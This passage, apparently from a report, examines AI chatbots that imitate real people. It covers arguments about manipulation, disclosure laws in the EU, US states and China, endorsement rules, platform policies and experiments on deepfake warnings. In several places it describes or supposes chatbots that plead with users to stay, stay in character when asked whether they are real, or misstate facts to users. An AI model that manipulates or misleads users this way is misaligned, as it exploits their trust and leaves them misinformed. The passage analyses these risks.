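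People who make this case expect the worst harm where users are vulnerable and the decisions are serious. Relatives choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient might defer to a model that sounds like the patient, even if they know something about the patient's wishes that the model does not. A court might treat a dead person's "twin" as a witness, although nobody can cross-examine it. Bereaved people could come to depend on a copy, and suffer what some researchers call a "second loss" when the company changes it or shuts it down. More generally, users may trust the system too much and tell it too much. Annoni and colleagues consider perhaps the most profound harm to be "phenomenal deception", the suggestion that the user is talking to someone with inner experience.

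These are predictions. The closest test Annoni and colleagues cite is an experiment on metaphors for crime, in which people who read about crime as a "virus" tended to favour social reform, while those who read about it as a "predator" tended to favour tougher enforcement. This makes it plausible that a name can shift opinions about policy, but it doesn't show that the word "twin" makes anyone trust a chatbot more. Annoni and colleagues want researchers to study how different labels affect users.

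### Influence without a false belief

Suppose an operator labels a stand-in plainly, avoids the word "twin" and makes sure that the answers are accurate. A critic can still object that the wrong person gave consent. The argument goes as follows:

1. People can waive only their own interests.
2. Users have an interest in not being manipulated, which is separate from the interest that the person copied has in controlling their own face and voice.
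3. It is possible to manipulate someone who has no false beliefs about what they are dealing with.

If all this is true, then a stand-in can wrong its users even though the person copied has consented and the label is accurate.

Few people would dispute the claims about whose interests are whose, but the claim about manipulation is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) gives an example. Irving wants Tonya to do something and cannot persuade her with reasons, so he could charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty or threaten to sulk. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, even if Tonya sees exactly what he is doing and he never says anything false. Similarly, a fan who knows that a romantic chatbot is software may still find it hard to leave when it begs them in a familiar voice to stay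 ten more minutes.

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and how much a label can achieve depends partly on which definition is right. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A voice's influence may stay hidden even when a label reveals where the voice comes from. Someone may know that Sewards's voice is synthetic without noticing that they believe it more readily than they would believe a stranger's.

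Another group of philosophers treats manipulation as trickery that can plant faulty emotions as well as false beliefs. On this view, it could be manipulative to make a user feel guilty about ending a chat with a program, provided the guilt is misplaced. A third group focuses on pressure and would condemn a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay, whatever the user believes. Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, take a middle position, treating secrecy as a common but not necessary feature of manipulation.

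The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation causes the most trouble for labelled stand-ins. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) defines it as influence that aims at some effect by a method that wasn't chosen to show people reasons. One of his examples is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos that keep people watching, whether or not they have a good reason to watch them. This kind of manipulation doesn't require lying or intending harm. An operator who gives a chatbot a singer's voice because fans then talk to it for longer is doing something similar, and labelling the voice as artificial doesn't change why the operator chose it.

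Klenk admits that his view needs care to avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative. It might also cover a lot of ordinary advertising. And a familiar identity sometimes does give users a reason to choose a chatbot. Users who want to learn what Peter Singer thinks can see from the name on his chatbot whose arguments they are reading. Klenk's objection is much stronger against Coco, the Meta character with Charli D'Amelio's face and a different name. Coco didn't claim to offer D'Amelio's opinions, so it is hard to see what her face contributed except appeal.

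Supporters can reply that users consent too, by choosing to open the chat. This argument works well for users who know what the stand-in is designed to do. It is less convincing for users who keep talking because the stand-in has manipulated their feelings, since most medical ethicists think manipulation makes consent invalid.

Users may also be partly responsible for being deceived. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) borrow the media scholar Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", which is mild, built into everyday technology, and something users take part in themselves. They conclude that designers and regulators should add friction to protect users. One could also conclude the opposite, that people who knowingly play along with an illusion are enjoying it and need no protection.

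### Actors, portraits and novels

The best reply to all these objections rests on that opposite conclusion. Audiences cry at plays although they know the actors are acting, and a portrait of a dead parent can comfort someone who knows it is paint. If being moved by a known imitation were wrong, most art would be wrong too. Non-rational influence is often harmless outside art as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview.

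The reply succeeds against the view that being moved by something you know is artificial is enough to make you a victim. It also works for stand-ins that people use as entertainment. It works less well for AI Mark, because constituents went to it for information such as how the politician voted. People who watch an actor play a politician don't change their beliefs about the real voting record, or at least know that they shouldn't. Unlike a play, a stand-in also responds to one person and can adjust to whatever keeps that person talking.

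An impressionist who takes questions from the audience is a closer comparison, because the impressionist replies on the spot, in a familiar voice, to people who know it is an imitation. But the audience expects jokes, and the impressionist is a person who is responsible for their words and can notice when someone in the audience is upset.

Users who treat a chatbot as fictional may still take its statements as fact. Neuroscience News reports on a study that found that people treat chatbots much like fictional characters, which explains why they feel no guilt about resetting one. According to the article, a friendly manner can lower people's guard when the conversation turns to politics or news, so that they accept false information.

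Annoni and colleagues use the comparison with actors differently. They think people who understand a stand-in as a "role-playing system" will keep an appropriate emotional distance from it. Dennett's remarks about the urge to treat machines as people suggest that many won't, though neither side has tested its claim.

### Banning and renaming

Another reply is that a ban on every AI copy of a person would forbid harmless uses. It would have stopped Singer's chatbot and the research model of Dennett, to which Dennett had agreed. It would also stop people from making copies of themselves for fun. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) notes the usual concerns about deception and overreliance, but also that some authors think humanlike chatbots may support users' autonomy, well-being and inclusion.

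This is a strong argument against a total ban, but it doesn't apply to Dennett if he only wanted to ban imitations without watermarks. It also doesn't answer the concern about manipulation, because a critic can accept stand-ins in general and still oppose particular uses, such as selling things to lonely fans. A defender of a wider ban would have to argue that nobody can separate the good uses from the bad ones in practice. Danaher and Nyholm's own doubts about controlling digital copies give that claim some support.

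Better wording would resolve much of what Annoni and colleagues object to. They say the technology's real benefits will emerge once people stop pretending that it can replicate a human identity, and they do not call for abolishing it. Besides "role-playing system", they suggest the term "linguistic pattern engine" for doctors, lawyers and policymakers. Danaher and Nyholm use "duplicate" and concede that some people find even that too strong.

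Renaming a product has less effect if everything else about it stays the same. AI Mark was never called a twin, but it had Sewards's name and voice and spoke as "I", which may suggest sameness more strongly than any noun in the terms of service. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer the flattering name, because "talk to a linguistic pattern engine" is a weak advertisement. And accurate wording corrects only beliefs, so it wouldn't help a user who already believes the right things and stays because the voice is hard to leave.

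### Which disagreements are about facts

Part of the dispute is about values. Two people could agree on every effect that a chatbot has on a fan and still disagree about whether the fan, who knows what it is and likes it, has been wronged. But much of the dispute turns on things that researchers could find out:

- Does knowing that a voice is artificial remove the extra trust that people give it because they recognise it? Dennett's argument reaches labelled stand-ins only if a good deal of that trust remains.
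- How often do a stand-in's answers match what the person would say, and can users tell when they don't? Supporters need the errors to be rare, or at least easy to notice.
- Do people who use a disclosed stand-in become attached to it in ways that leave them worse off, or do they mostly treat it as a story they can put down?
- Does the name matter? If people trust a "role-playing system" with a familiar face just as much as a "digital twin" with the same face, renaming will achieve little.
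- Can the person copied, or the company, really stop a stand-in once it is in use? Consent that people can withdraw is worth much more if they can.
- Do approved and labelled copies make it easier to pass off fake ones as real, or do they teach the public to be suspicious? Dennett feared for trust in general, including among people who never use a stand-in.

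## What disclosure rules require, and what a label leaves out

As of December 2026, the European Union, China and several US states require operators to tell users that certain chatbots are AI. The rules differ on which chatbots need a notice, how often users must see it, and whether a voice message needs a separate notice.

In a hypothetical case, a singer approves a chatbot of herself, which a start-up builds on another company's language model. Fans pay a subscription to text with it. It also sends them voice messages in a clone of her voice and sometimes recommends a face cream whose maker pays her a commission.

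### The European duty to identify an AI

The main European rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which older papers often cite as Article 52, its number in the drafts. The EU's amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed several parts of the Act, but the duties that matter most for stand-ins have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned.

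These duties fall on different parties. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, the provider, which is the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, must design it so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. The deployer, who is anyone using the system professionally, must disclose that any deepfakes they make are artificial.

In the example, the start-up is the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a company becomes a provider when it modifies another company's system and releases the result under its own name. The company can be based outside Europe, as long as it offers the chatbot there.

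The start-up would need no notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the chatbot was an AI. The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies. The singer's chatbot almost certainly doesn't, because its human-sounding voice and profile picture of a person make it less obvious that it is an AI, and the fans probably include children. The Commission adds that people can know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one.

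The start-up can choose the form of the notice, such as a first message in which the chatbot identifies itself as an AI, or a prominent banner. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, nor is an invisible watermark, the word "assistant" or a general statement that the website uses AI. In a voice conversation, the notice has to be in words, not just a tone.

One prominent notice at the start of a session will usually be enough. But the European Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where users may become emotionally attached, as with AI companions. A chatbot for devoted fans is probably another such case. The Commission sets no interval, so one company might remind fans every hour and another once an evening, and both could claim to comply. It also warns against showing so many notices that users stop noticing them.

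The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks what it is or seems confused about it. A romantic chatbot that stayed in character when a fan asked "is it really you?" would break this rule, even if the fan had seen a disclosure banner an hour earlier.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities handle most enforcement. The start-up would therefore answer to one of them. The Commission's AI Office handles chatbots from companies that also make the underlying model, as Meta does. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

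### Voice messages and the deepfake rule

A fan who plays one of the singer's voice messages has already seen the notice in the chat, but the deepfake rule may require another notice inside the message.

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission takes "existing" to cover anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic invented influencer can therefore count as a deepfake under European law, although the word usually means a fake of a real person.

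It is debatable whether the voice messages are deepfakes. The start-up could argue that people who subscribed to an AI chatbot don't expect real recordings, and the European Commission tells deployers to consider what their audience expects. But content can be a deepfake even if no one intends to deceive, and it may be enough that children or other vulnerable listeners would believe it is real. The Commission's examples include a podcast with cloned voices of its regular presenters, and a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates staff on the year's results. A cautious operator would treat each voice message as a deepfake.

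The deployer would then have to label every message. The deployer could be the start-up or the singer, depending on who decides how to use the chatbot, since an individual who regularly earns money from a system counts as a professional user. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes a voluntary code, published in June 2026, that gives deployers one way to comply. The code calls for a spoken disclaimer at the start of audio-only content, so even a ten-second goodnight message would open with a statement that the voice is artificial. For images and video, the EU offers a free icon with the letters "AI", and long or live videos should show the label repeatedly. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate.

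Fans may also forward the messages. The European Commission does not expect deployers to plan for everyone a recording might reach through other people. Still, a spoken disclaimer stays in a forwarded recording unless somebody cuts it out, while a banner in the chat window is not forwarded with it.

A third duty requires providers to embed marks that software can read in synthetic content. Of the labelling duties, the July amendment postponed only this one, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August, which had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay did not apply to the notices for chatbot users or the labels on deepfakes. The marks don't replace those notices or labels, because listeners can't hear them.

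The deepfake rule is lighter for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, where a mention in the end credits may be enough. The singer could use this lighter rule for a film that includes a digital copy of herself. It is much less likely to cover her chatbot when the chatbot is selling things, since the European Commission excludes purely commercial content, such as a video in which a synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product.

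People who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons do not have to label them, even if they post them on social media. A fan could therefore make an unlabelled copy of the singer for fun without breaking this part of the Act. The company that supplied the tool would still have to put machine-readable marks in the output.

A separate rule requires labels on AI-written text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission does not regard a chatbot's answer to a single user as published, so a written reply from an MP's chatbot about welfare policy would need only the general notice that the chatbot is an AI, even though many constituents might receive similar replies.

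Complying with Article 50 doesn't make a stand-in lawful, because data protection law and people's rights over their image and voice still apply. In France, however, a label can sometimes substitute for consent. DLA Piper notes that the French criminal code punishes people who circulate AI content depicting an identifiable person without consent, unless the content is evidently artificial or expressly labelled as such.

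### State laws in the United States

The governor approved California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), in October 2025. It covers more than products sold as companions. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that it seems to cover any system capable of meeting a user's social or emotional needs. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists the exclusions, such as chatbots that only do customer service and game characters that can only discuss the game. The law would almost certainly cover the singer's chatbot.

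Even so, the start-up may not have to tell adult fans that the chatbot is artificial. *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, as published by Public.law, requires operators to give clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing they were interacting with a human. If the chatbot's name contains "AI" and all its advertising describes it as AI, the start-up can argue that no reasonable fan would be misled. Skadden notes that the law does not explain how to apply the test, and suggests that companies may want to be cautious because they could face civil claims.

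The rules are stricter when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the user that they are interacting with an AI, and must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours of continuing use.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to give a spoken or written notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The law has no reasonable-person test. The opening notice is required only once a day. A fan who chatted from 7:00 to 10:30 p.m. would get two notices. Someone who opened the app for five minutes ten times a day might get only one.

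The New York law covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that only answered questions about tour dates would not be covered. The start-up could therefore have to notify New York fans because it had added memory and unprompted questions about their feelings, even if the voice and face had not changed.

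ZwillGen mentions similar notice requirements in Colorado, Utah and Maine. An operator with fans across the country will probably find it easier to follow the strictest notice schedule everywhere than to work out where each fan is.

### China's labels and reminders

Since September 2025, China has required providers to put visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, along with hidden marks in the file. Rules in force since 2023 already required conspicuous labels on services that imitate voices or simulate a person in conversation.

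A voice message can be labeled with spoken words or a rhythm. The national standard that accompanies the rules specifies one short and one long sound, then two short ones, which is Morse code for "AI". The European Commission accepts such sounds only in addition to words. A rhythm is less intrusive than a spoken sentence, but only listeners who have learned its meaning will understand it.

China's rules on services that imitate human personalities, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in draft in December 2025, cover the user's relationship with the chatbot as well as what the chatbot says. The draft required a prominent notice that the user was interacting with an AI. Pop-ups were to repeat this at first use, at each new login, and when users showed signs of dependence. After two hours of continuous use, another pop-up was to suggest a break. A fan who logged in five times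 a day would get five reminders, where New York might require only one. To spot dependence, the operator would also have to analyse what fans wrote, so a rule meant to protect them would give it a reason to watch them more closely.

The draft also barred operators from imitating the relatives of elderly users. Labelling such a stand-in would not have made it acceptable.

### Recommending a cream it cannot have used

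Suppose a fan complains of dry skin to a chatbot that imitates a singer, and it replies in the singer's voice, "I use this cream every night." The fan may know that the voice is artificial and still believe that the singer uses the cream.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) last revised its Endorsement Guides in 2023. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions or experience of someone other than the advertiser. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and if the advertisement presents the endorser as a user of the product, the endorser must have used it.

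How this applies depends on whether fans take the endorser to be the software or the singer. Any claim to have used the cream is false if the endorser is the software, but it can be true of the singer if she uses the cream. Fans would probably take the endorser to be the singer, since the chatbot has her name and voice. "I tried it this morning and thought of you" would be false on either reading.

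Advertisers may use a celebrity's endorsement only while they have good reason to believe that the celebrity still holds the view. This is manageable with a fixed television script but much harder when a language model writes a new recommendation for each fan, because a singer who endorses a cream has not approved the wording of each one. The safest design would probably limit the chatbot to statements she had checked, and remove them when she stopped using the product. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans testimonials that misrepresent whether a celebrity has used a product, and lets the agency seek fines.

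The FTC also expects advertisers to disclose payments that the audience would not expect and that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. Most viewers assume that a singer in a television advertisement is paid, but a fan in a private conversation may not. In a voice message, the disclosure should be audible too, so a line of text under the play button would not be enough.

New York has another advertising law, in force since June 2026, that requires conspicuous disclosure of "synthetic performers". It applies only to figures that viewers cannot recognise as a particular real performer. An advertiser could therefore have to disclose an invented actor such as Tilly Norwood, but this law would not require it to disclose an AI copy of the singer. Other laws on the use of a performer's likeness deal with copies of real people.

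In Europe, the deepfake label does not cover payment, but consumer law bans traders from hiding a message's commercial purpose. The European Commission adds that a subscription chatbot's reliance on AI may be an essential characteristic, which traders must disclose before consumers sign up. This applies even where the AI Act would treat the interaction as obviously artificial. The maker of the cream may have no labelling duty of its own under the AI Act, because a company that commissions advertising without controlling how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

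A voice message that recommends the cream to a European fan may therefore need two spoken statements, one that the voice is AI-generated and one that the singer earns a commission. In the United States, the message may need the statement about the commission even in a state that doesn't require the one about AI.

### The platforms' own rules

Companies that host or supply stand-ins also have policies on copying real people. These differ mainly in whether they allow a copy made without the person's consent if it is labeled as artificial.

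OpenAI's usage policies forbid using someone's likeness, including their voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Read literally, the policy might allow an unapproved copy with a clear enough label. But in January 2024, under an earlier version of its rules, OpenAI suspended Delphi, the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination. Delphi had built the chatbot for a political group that supported Phillips, and users saw a disclaimer that it was an AI. OpenAI said its rules banned political campaigning and impersonation without consent.

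Google's policy on generative AI forbids impersonating people "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", which leaves room for labelled copies made without the person's approval. In August 2025 Reuters found flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift and other celebrities on Meta's platforms, made without their permission. A Meta spokesman said such characters were acceptable if labelled as parodies, but Reuters found that some had no such label.

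Character.AI, whose users create and share chatbots, warns in each chat that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. This warning suits a fictional character such as a wizard, but it fits an authorised stand-in for a real person poorly. A singer wants fans to believe the tour dates a stand-in gives them, and an MP wants constituents to believe its account of his policies. If users ignore the warning whenever a stand-in gives real information, they may also ignore it when the stand-in makes something up.

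European law places few direct obligations on platforms that only host other people's content. The European Commission does not treat them as deployers but encourages them to preserve labels. But the Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce certain risks to society, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure.

All these companies would probably allow the singer's chatbot, since she agreed to it. But their policies mostly leave it to the operator to obtain consent, and users may never see evidence of it.

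### What a fuller label could state

A more informative label might read:

> This is an AI imitation of the singer. She approved it in March 2026. It uses her interviews up to 2025 and may say things she has never said. She and her manager can read your messages. She receives part of your subscription fee.

Existing law requires some of this information, though often somewhere other than in the chat.

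Neither the AI Act nor the California and New York laws on companion chatbots require the operator to state whether the person copied has agreed. EU consumer law bans misleading claims about approval, including invented endorsements, but this ban doesn't oblige an honest operator to say that approval has ended. CarynAI's fans could not have learned from an accurate "AI" label whether Caryn Marjorie still approved. A dated statement of her approval, with a duty to remove it when she withdrew, would have been more useful to them.

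The closest existing rule concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or entering into contracts. The European Commission says that they must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If the singer's chatbot began selling concert tickets, it would have to tell fans whom it was selling them for. It is less clear whether this duty applies when the chatbot is only chatting.

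European data protection law requires companies to tell people who will receive their personal data, or at least what categories of recipient. A long privacy notice that mentions "partners" might comply, but few fans would conclude from it that a singer's manager could read their messages. Instagram goes further by warning users in the chat itself that creators may read it. When a user asks who can read the chat, the answer should be fixed text that the company has checked, because a language model can get it wrong, as Dara Ladjevardian's chatbot did.

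The AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. That summary covers the model underneath a stand-in, but not the interviews or letters used to make it resemble a singer. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further, requiring developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including data used in fine-tuning. A start-up that further trained a model on the singer's interviews may have to describe them. If it put the same interviews in a prompt, or let the software search them, it probably wouldn't have to, although fans would have just as much reason to want to know.

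Advertising rules cover the commission on the cream, but no rule described here requires the start-up to reveal how it splits subscription revenue with the singer. Some fans might not care, but it could matter to those who subscribe partly to support her. European consumer law requires traders to identify themselves before a customer signs up for a paid service, so fans should at least be able to learn which company they are paying.

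A label does not tell users how reliable an AI stand-in is. According to the European Commission, the chatbot notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust". But the code of practice for deepfakes covers only where content comes from, and DLA Piper stresses that a label under the code does not mean the content is trustworthy. A fan who reads "AI" learns that errors are possible, but not whether the chatbot is more reliable about the singer's songs than about her opinions. Daniel Dennett proposed a list of questions that a system cannot responsibly answer. Such a list would fill this gap, but none of these labelling rules requires one.

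Users already skip notices, and a longer label could make them miss the important sentence. It would probably work better to keep the short "AI" notice always visible, put the details one tap away, and give the chatbot fixed answers for when a fan asks who approved it or who can read the chat.

Fraudsters can also copy a label, for example by typing "approved by the singer" under an unauthorised clone, so fans would need a way to check the claim. The European Commission suggests storing electronic credentials in the EU's digital identity wallets to verify an AI agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. A similar credential could record the singer's approval and become invalid if she withdrew it.

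## Whether knowing it is artificial stops a familiar face from influencing people

Disclosure rules assume that people who know a face or voice is artificial can allow for that when they decide what to believe. Daniel Dennett doubted this because he thought the urge to treat a humanlike machine as a person was almost too strong to resist. Psychologists have found another reason for doubt, called the continued influence effect: people often keep using information after they learn it is false. Someone who hears that a café gave its customers food poisoning may still avoid it after hearing that the report was a mistake.

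Most of the relevant experiments test things that only partly resemble an approved, talking stand-in, such as fake confessions, celebrity customer service agents, avatars of doctors and chatbots that argue for a policy.

### Fake confessions that viewers knew were fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Clark and Lewandowsky preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

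In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a local government official, John Carter, seemed to admit to taking a bribe. Carter was fictional. The researchers had filmed an actor in a bar and used software to replace his face with another actor's. Before the video, some participants read a warning that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by a short explanation of deepfakes. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

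In the first experiment, viewers who were warned about the deepfake confession were still influenced by it. Their ratings averaged 0.87, compared with −0.40 for the control group, who heard no confession. The experiment could not show how much the warning helped, because every viewer of the deepfake received it.

The second experiment could. It added viewers who got no warning, viewers who got only a general one ("Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos"), and viewers who saw the original recording without the face swap. The average guilt ratings were:

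| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Original recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group's guilt rating averaged −0.29. Without a warning, the deepfake raised the average by 2.43 points, to 2.14. With the specific warning, it raised the average by 0.91 points, about 37% of its effect without a warning.

To check whether the remaining effect came from people who did not believe the warning, Clark and Lewandowsky looked only at the 47 participants who had read either warning and then agreed that the video was a deepfake. These participants averaged 0.43, which is 0.72 points above the control group, or about 30% of the full effect. Of the 47, 21 (45%) called Carter guilty and cited the video's content as a reason, compared with 5 of the 48 in the control group. These groups are small, so the true remaining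 effect could be close to zero or quite large.

Many people who recognised the deepfake seem to have relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of the 28 who read the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake, 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and only 12 mentioned the warning. As deepfakes improve, viewers will find fewer flaws and will have to depend more on warnings.

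The general warning did not make people more likely to think that the video was fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings, even for the original recording. A standing notice that AI messages "may be inaccurate", like the one on Instagram's creator chatbots, might similarly make users doubt both true and false answers.

The third experiment showed British participants an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Among unwarned viewers of the deepfake, 87.5% believed the confession because of the video. Among viewers who got the specific warning, 56% did, including 15 of the 30 who agreed that the video was fake. The experiment had no control group without a confession, so it cannot show what share of the video's effect remained after the warning. It still makes the earlier results more convincing, because the story,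 technology and country were all different.

All three experiments asked people to judge a fictional person from a fictional deepfake, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that this may have confused participants about the task. Some may have answered according to the story, in which Carter took the money, when the researchers wanted to know what they thought a fake video proved. No participant's written explanation showed signs of this confusion, but the researchers could not rule it out. Someone who sees a deepfake of their real MP is much less likely to be confused in this way.

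### Warning that the content is probably false

The warnings about Carter and Palmer said that the video was fake, but not that the confession was untrue. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues including Clark and Lewandowsky, tested a blunter warning on 1,250 people in Britain.

All participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Four of the five groups then watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast claimed to have seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. Two of these groups first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The warning lowered their ratings of Whittaker's guilt considerably, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had only read about the accident did.

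The researchers also varied the witness's accent. They expected British participants to believe her less if she sounded Indian, but participants believed her slightly more and were less likely to think the video was fake. One possible reason is that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent.

In a second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. With both the warning and the unflattering introduction, the video still had about half the effect of the respected doctor's video shown without a warning. The warning made more difference when the witness seemed respectable. Spearing and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, since deepfakes of trusted people could do the most damage, but the respectable witness may simply have had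 more influence to lose.

Their explanation for the remaining influence is that people build a mental model of an event and dislike gaps in it. If a warning discredits the accusation against the only suspect in a hit-and-run, people have no other driver to put in their model, so they keep using the accusation. A correction should therefore work better if it supplies a replacement. If this also applies to AI stand-ins, a constituent whom AI Mark has misinformed about the Universal Credit vote needs to hear how Mark Sewards voted, because a reminder that the chatbot is an AI would leave the gap unfilled.

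### Politicians whom viewers already knew

Viewers had no earlier opinion of Carter, Palmer or Whittaker, but most people who use a stand-in know something about the person it imitates. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning may work better when a deepfake contradicts what a well-known person has said before.

The evidence on real politicians is mixed. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and his colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some Americans saw a deepfake of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

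Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than real speeches, which makes sense if they knew roughly what Pelosi and Buma stood for. They still thought worse of both politicians after watching, and the drop was largest among supporters, who had a higher opinion of them to begin with. A fact-check shown after the video made viewers believe it even less, but did not restore their opinion of the politicians. The deepfakes did not change viewers' wider political beliefs.

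Most of the damage faded within the week. American viewers who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, although they did not find it any more believable. Repetition matters for stand-ins because a fan may talk to one every day. But a stand-in approved by the person it represents is unlikely to denounce that person's values, so the shock that hurt Pelosi and Buma may be rare.

It is also unclear whether the moving face caused any of these effects. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found inconclusive evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive. Many of the studies did not compare a deepfake with the same false claim in writing. A written confession attributed to John Carter and labelled a forgery might have left people just as suspicious of him.

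### A famous face on a customer service agent

Unlike the fake confessions, some experiments give an identical assistant different faces, so any difference in trust must come from the face.

*Celebrity at Your Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested a customer service agent that looked and sounded like the actor Hugh Jackman. The more participants perceived the agent as a celebrity, the more able, benevolent and honest they thought it was, and the more willing they were to use the service. They also forgave its mistakes more readily than those of a non-celebrity agent. Errors did the same damage whether a human or an AI controlled the agent. Participants thought an AI-controlled agent was less benevolent than a human-controlled one, but they were more willing to use it.

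In two later experiments, reported in *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, the same researchers (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) again found that a celebrity's likeness made an agent seem more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, and that people engaged with it more. The likeness also softened reactions to errors. These effects appeared whether a human or an AI controlled the agent, although the celebrity's face did not improve the service.

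These results are the closest experimental support for the critics' worry about familiar faces. An agent that looks like Jackman still seems to benefit from the resemblance when users know he is not really handling their complaint. His fame is no evidence that the agent will find a lost parcel, so using his likeness may count as manipulation on Michael Klenk's definition. Indiana University's project page, *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, lists user manipulation among the project's ethical concerns.

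However, customers who forgive the agent have usually noticed that something went wrong, so their forgiveness doesn't mean they believed the error. The more serious danger with a stand-in is an error that nobody notices, such as a false statement about how an MP voted. These results don't show whether a famous face makes people check less carefully.

The effect of a familiar face depends on how intelligent the agent seems. *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase Decisions* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026) compared copies of celebrities, copies of experts and realistic but invented figures. It measured emotional trust, which comes from feelings, and cognitive trust, which comes from judging someone competent. When the agent seemed unintelligent, people felt more emotional trust in the invented figure than in the copies, and its identity made no difference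 to cognitive trust. When it seemed intelligent, both kinds of copy earned more emotional trust than the invented figure, and copies of experts earned the most cognitive trust. Better language models may therefore make familiar faces more influential, because people are disappointed by a copy that seems unintelligent.

Trusting an expert's AI copy is reasonable if the copy has the expert's knowledge and the question is in the expert's field, but people do not always check either condition. In *AI-Enhanced Virtual Reality Self-Talk for Psychological Counseling*, participants received counselling from AI avatars of well-known people, including Albert Einstein. Some said they valued the advice because of the celebrity's reputation rather than its content. Einstein's scientific reputation is a poor reason to take a language model's advice about feelings. However, this was a small, interview-style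 study, and fame did not appeal to everybody. Other participants wanted an avatar they could "relate to and love more".

### When a copy persuades less than the real person

Wang, Wu and Ni (2026) found in *The detachment of responsibility* that a labelled AI copy can be less persuasive than the person it imitates. They showed 211 Chinese participants a short video encouraging them to get screened for pancreatic cancer. The speaker was either a real man or an AI avatar of him, presented as either a hospital cancer specialist or a video blogger. The avatar videos carried a notice that AI had generated them. The researchers told all participants that the real man had written the message.

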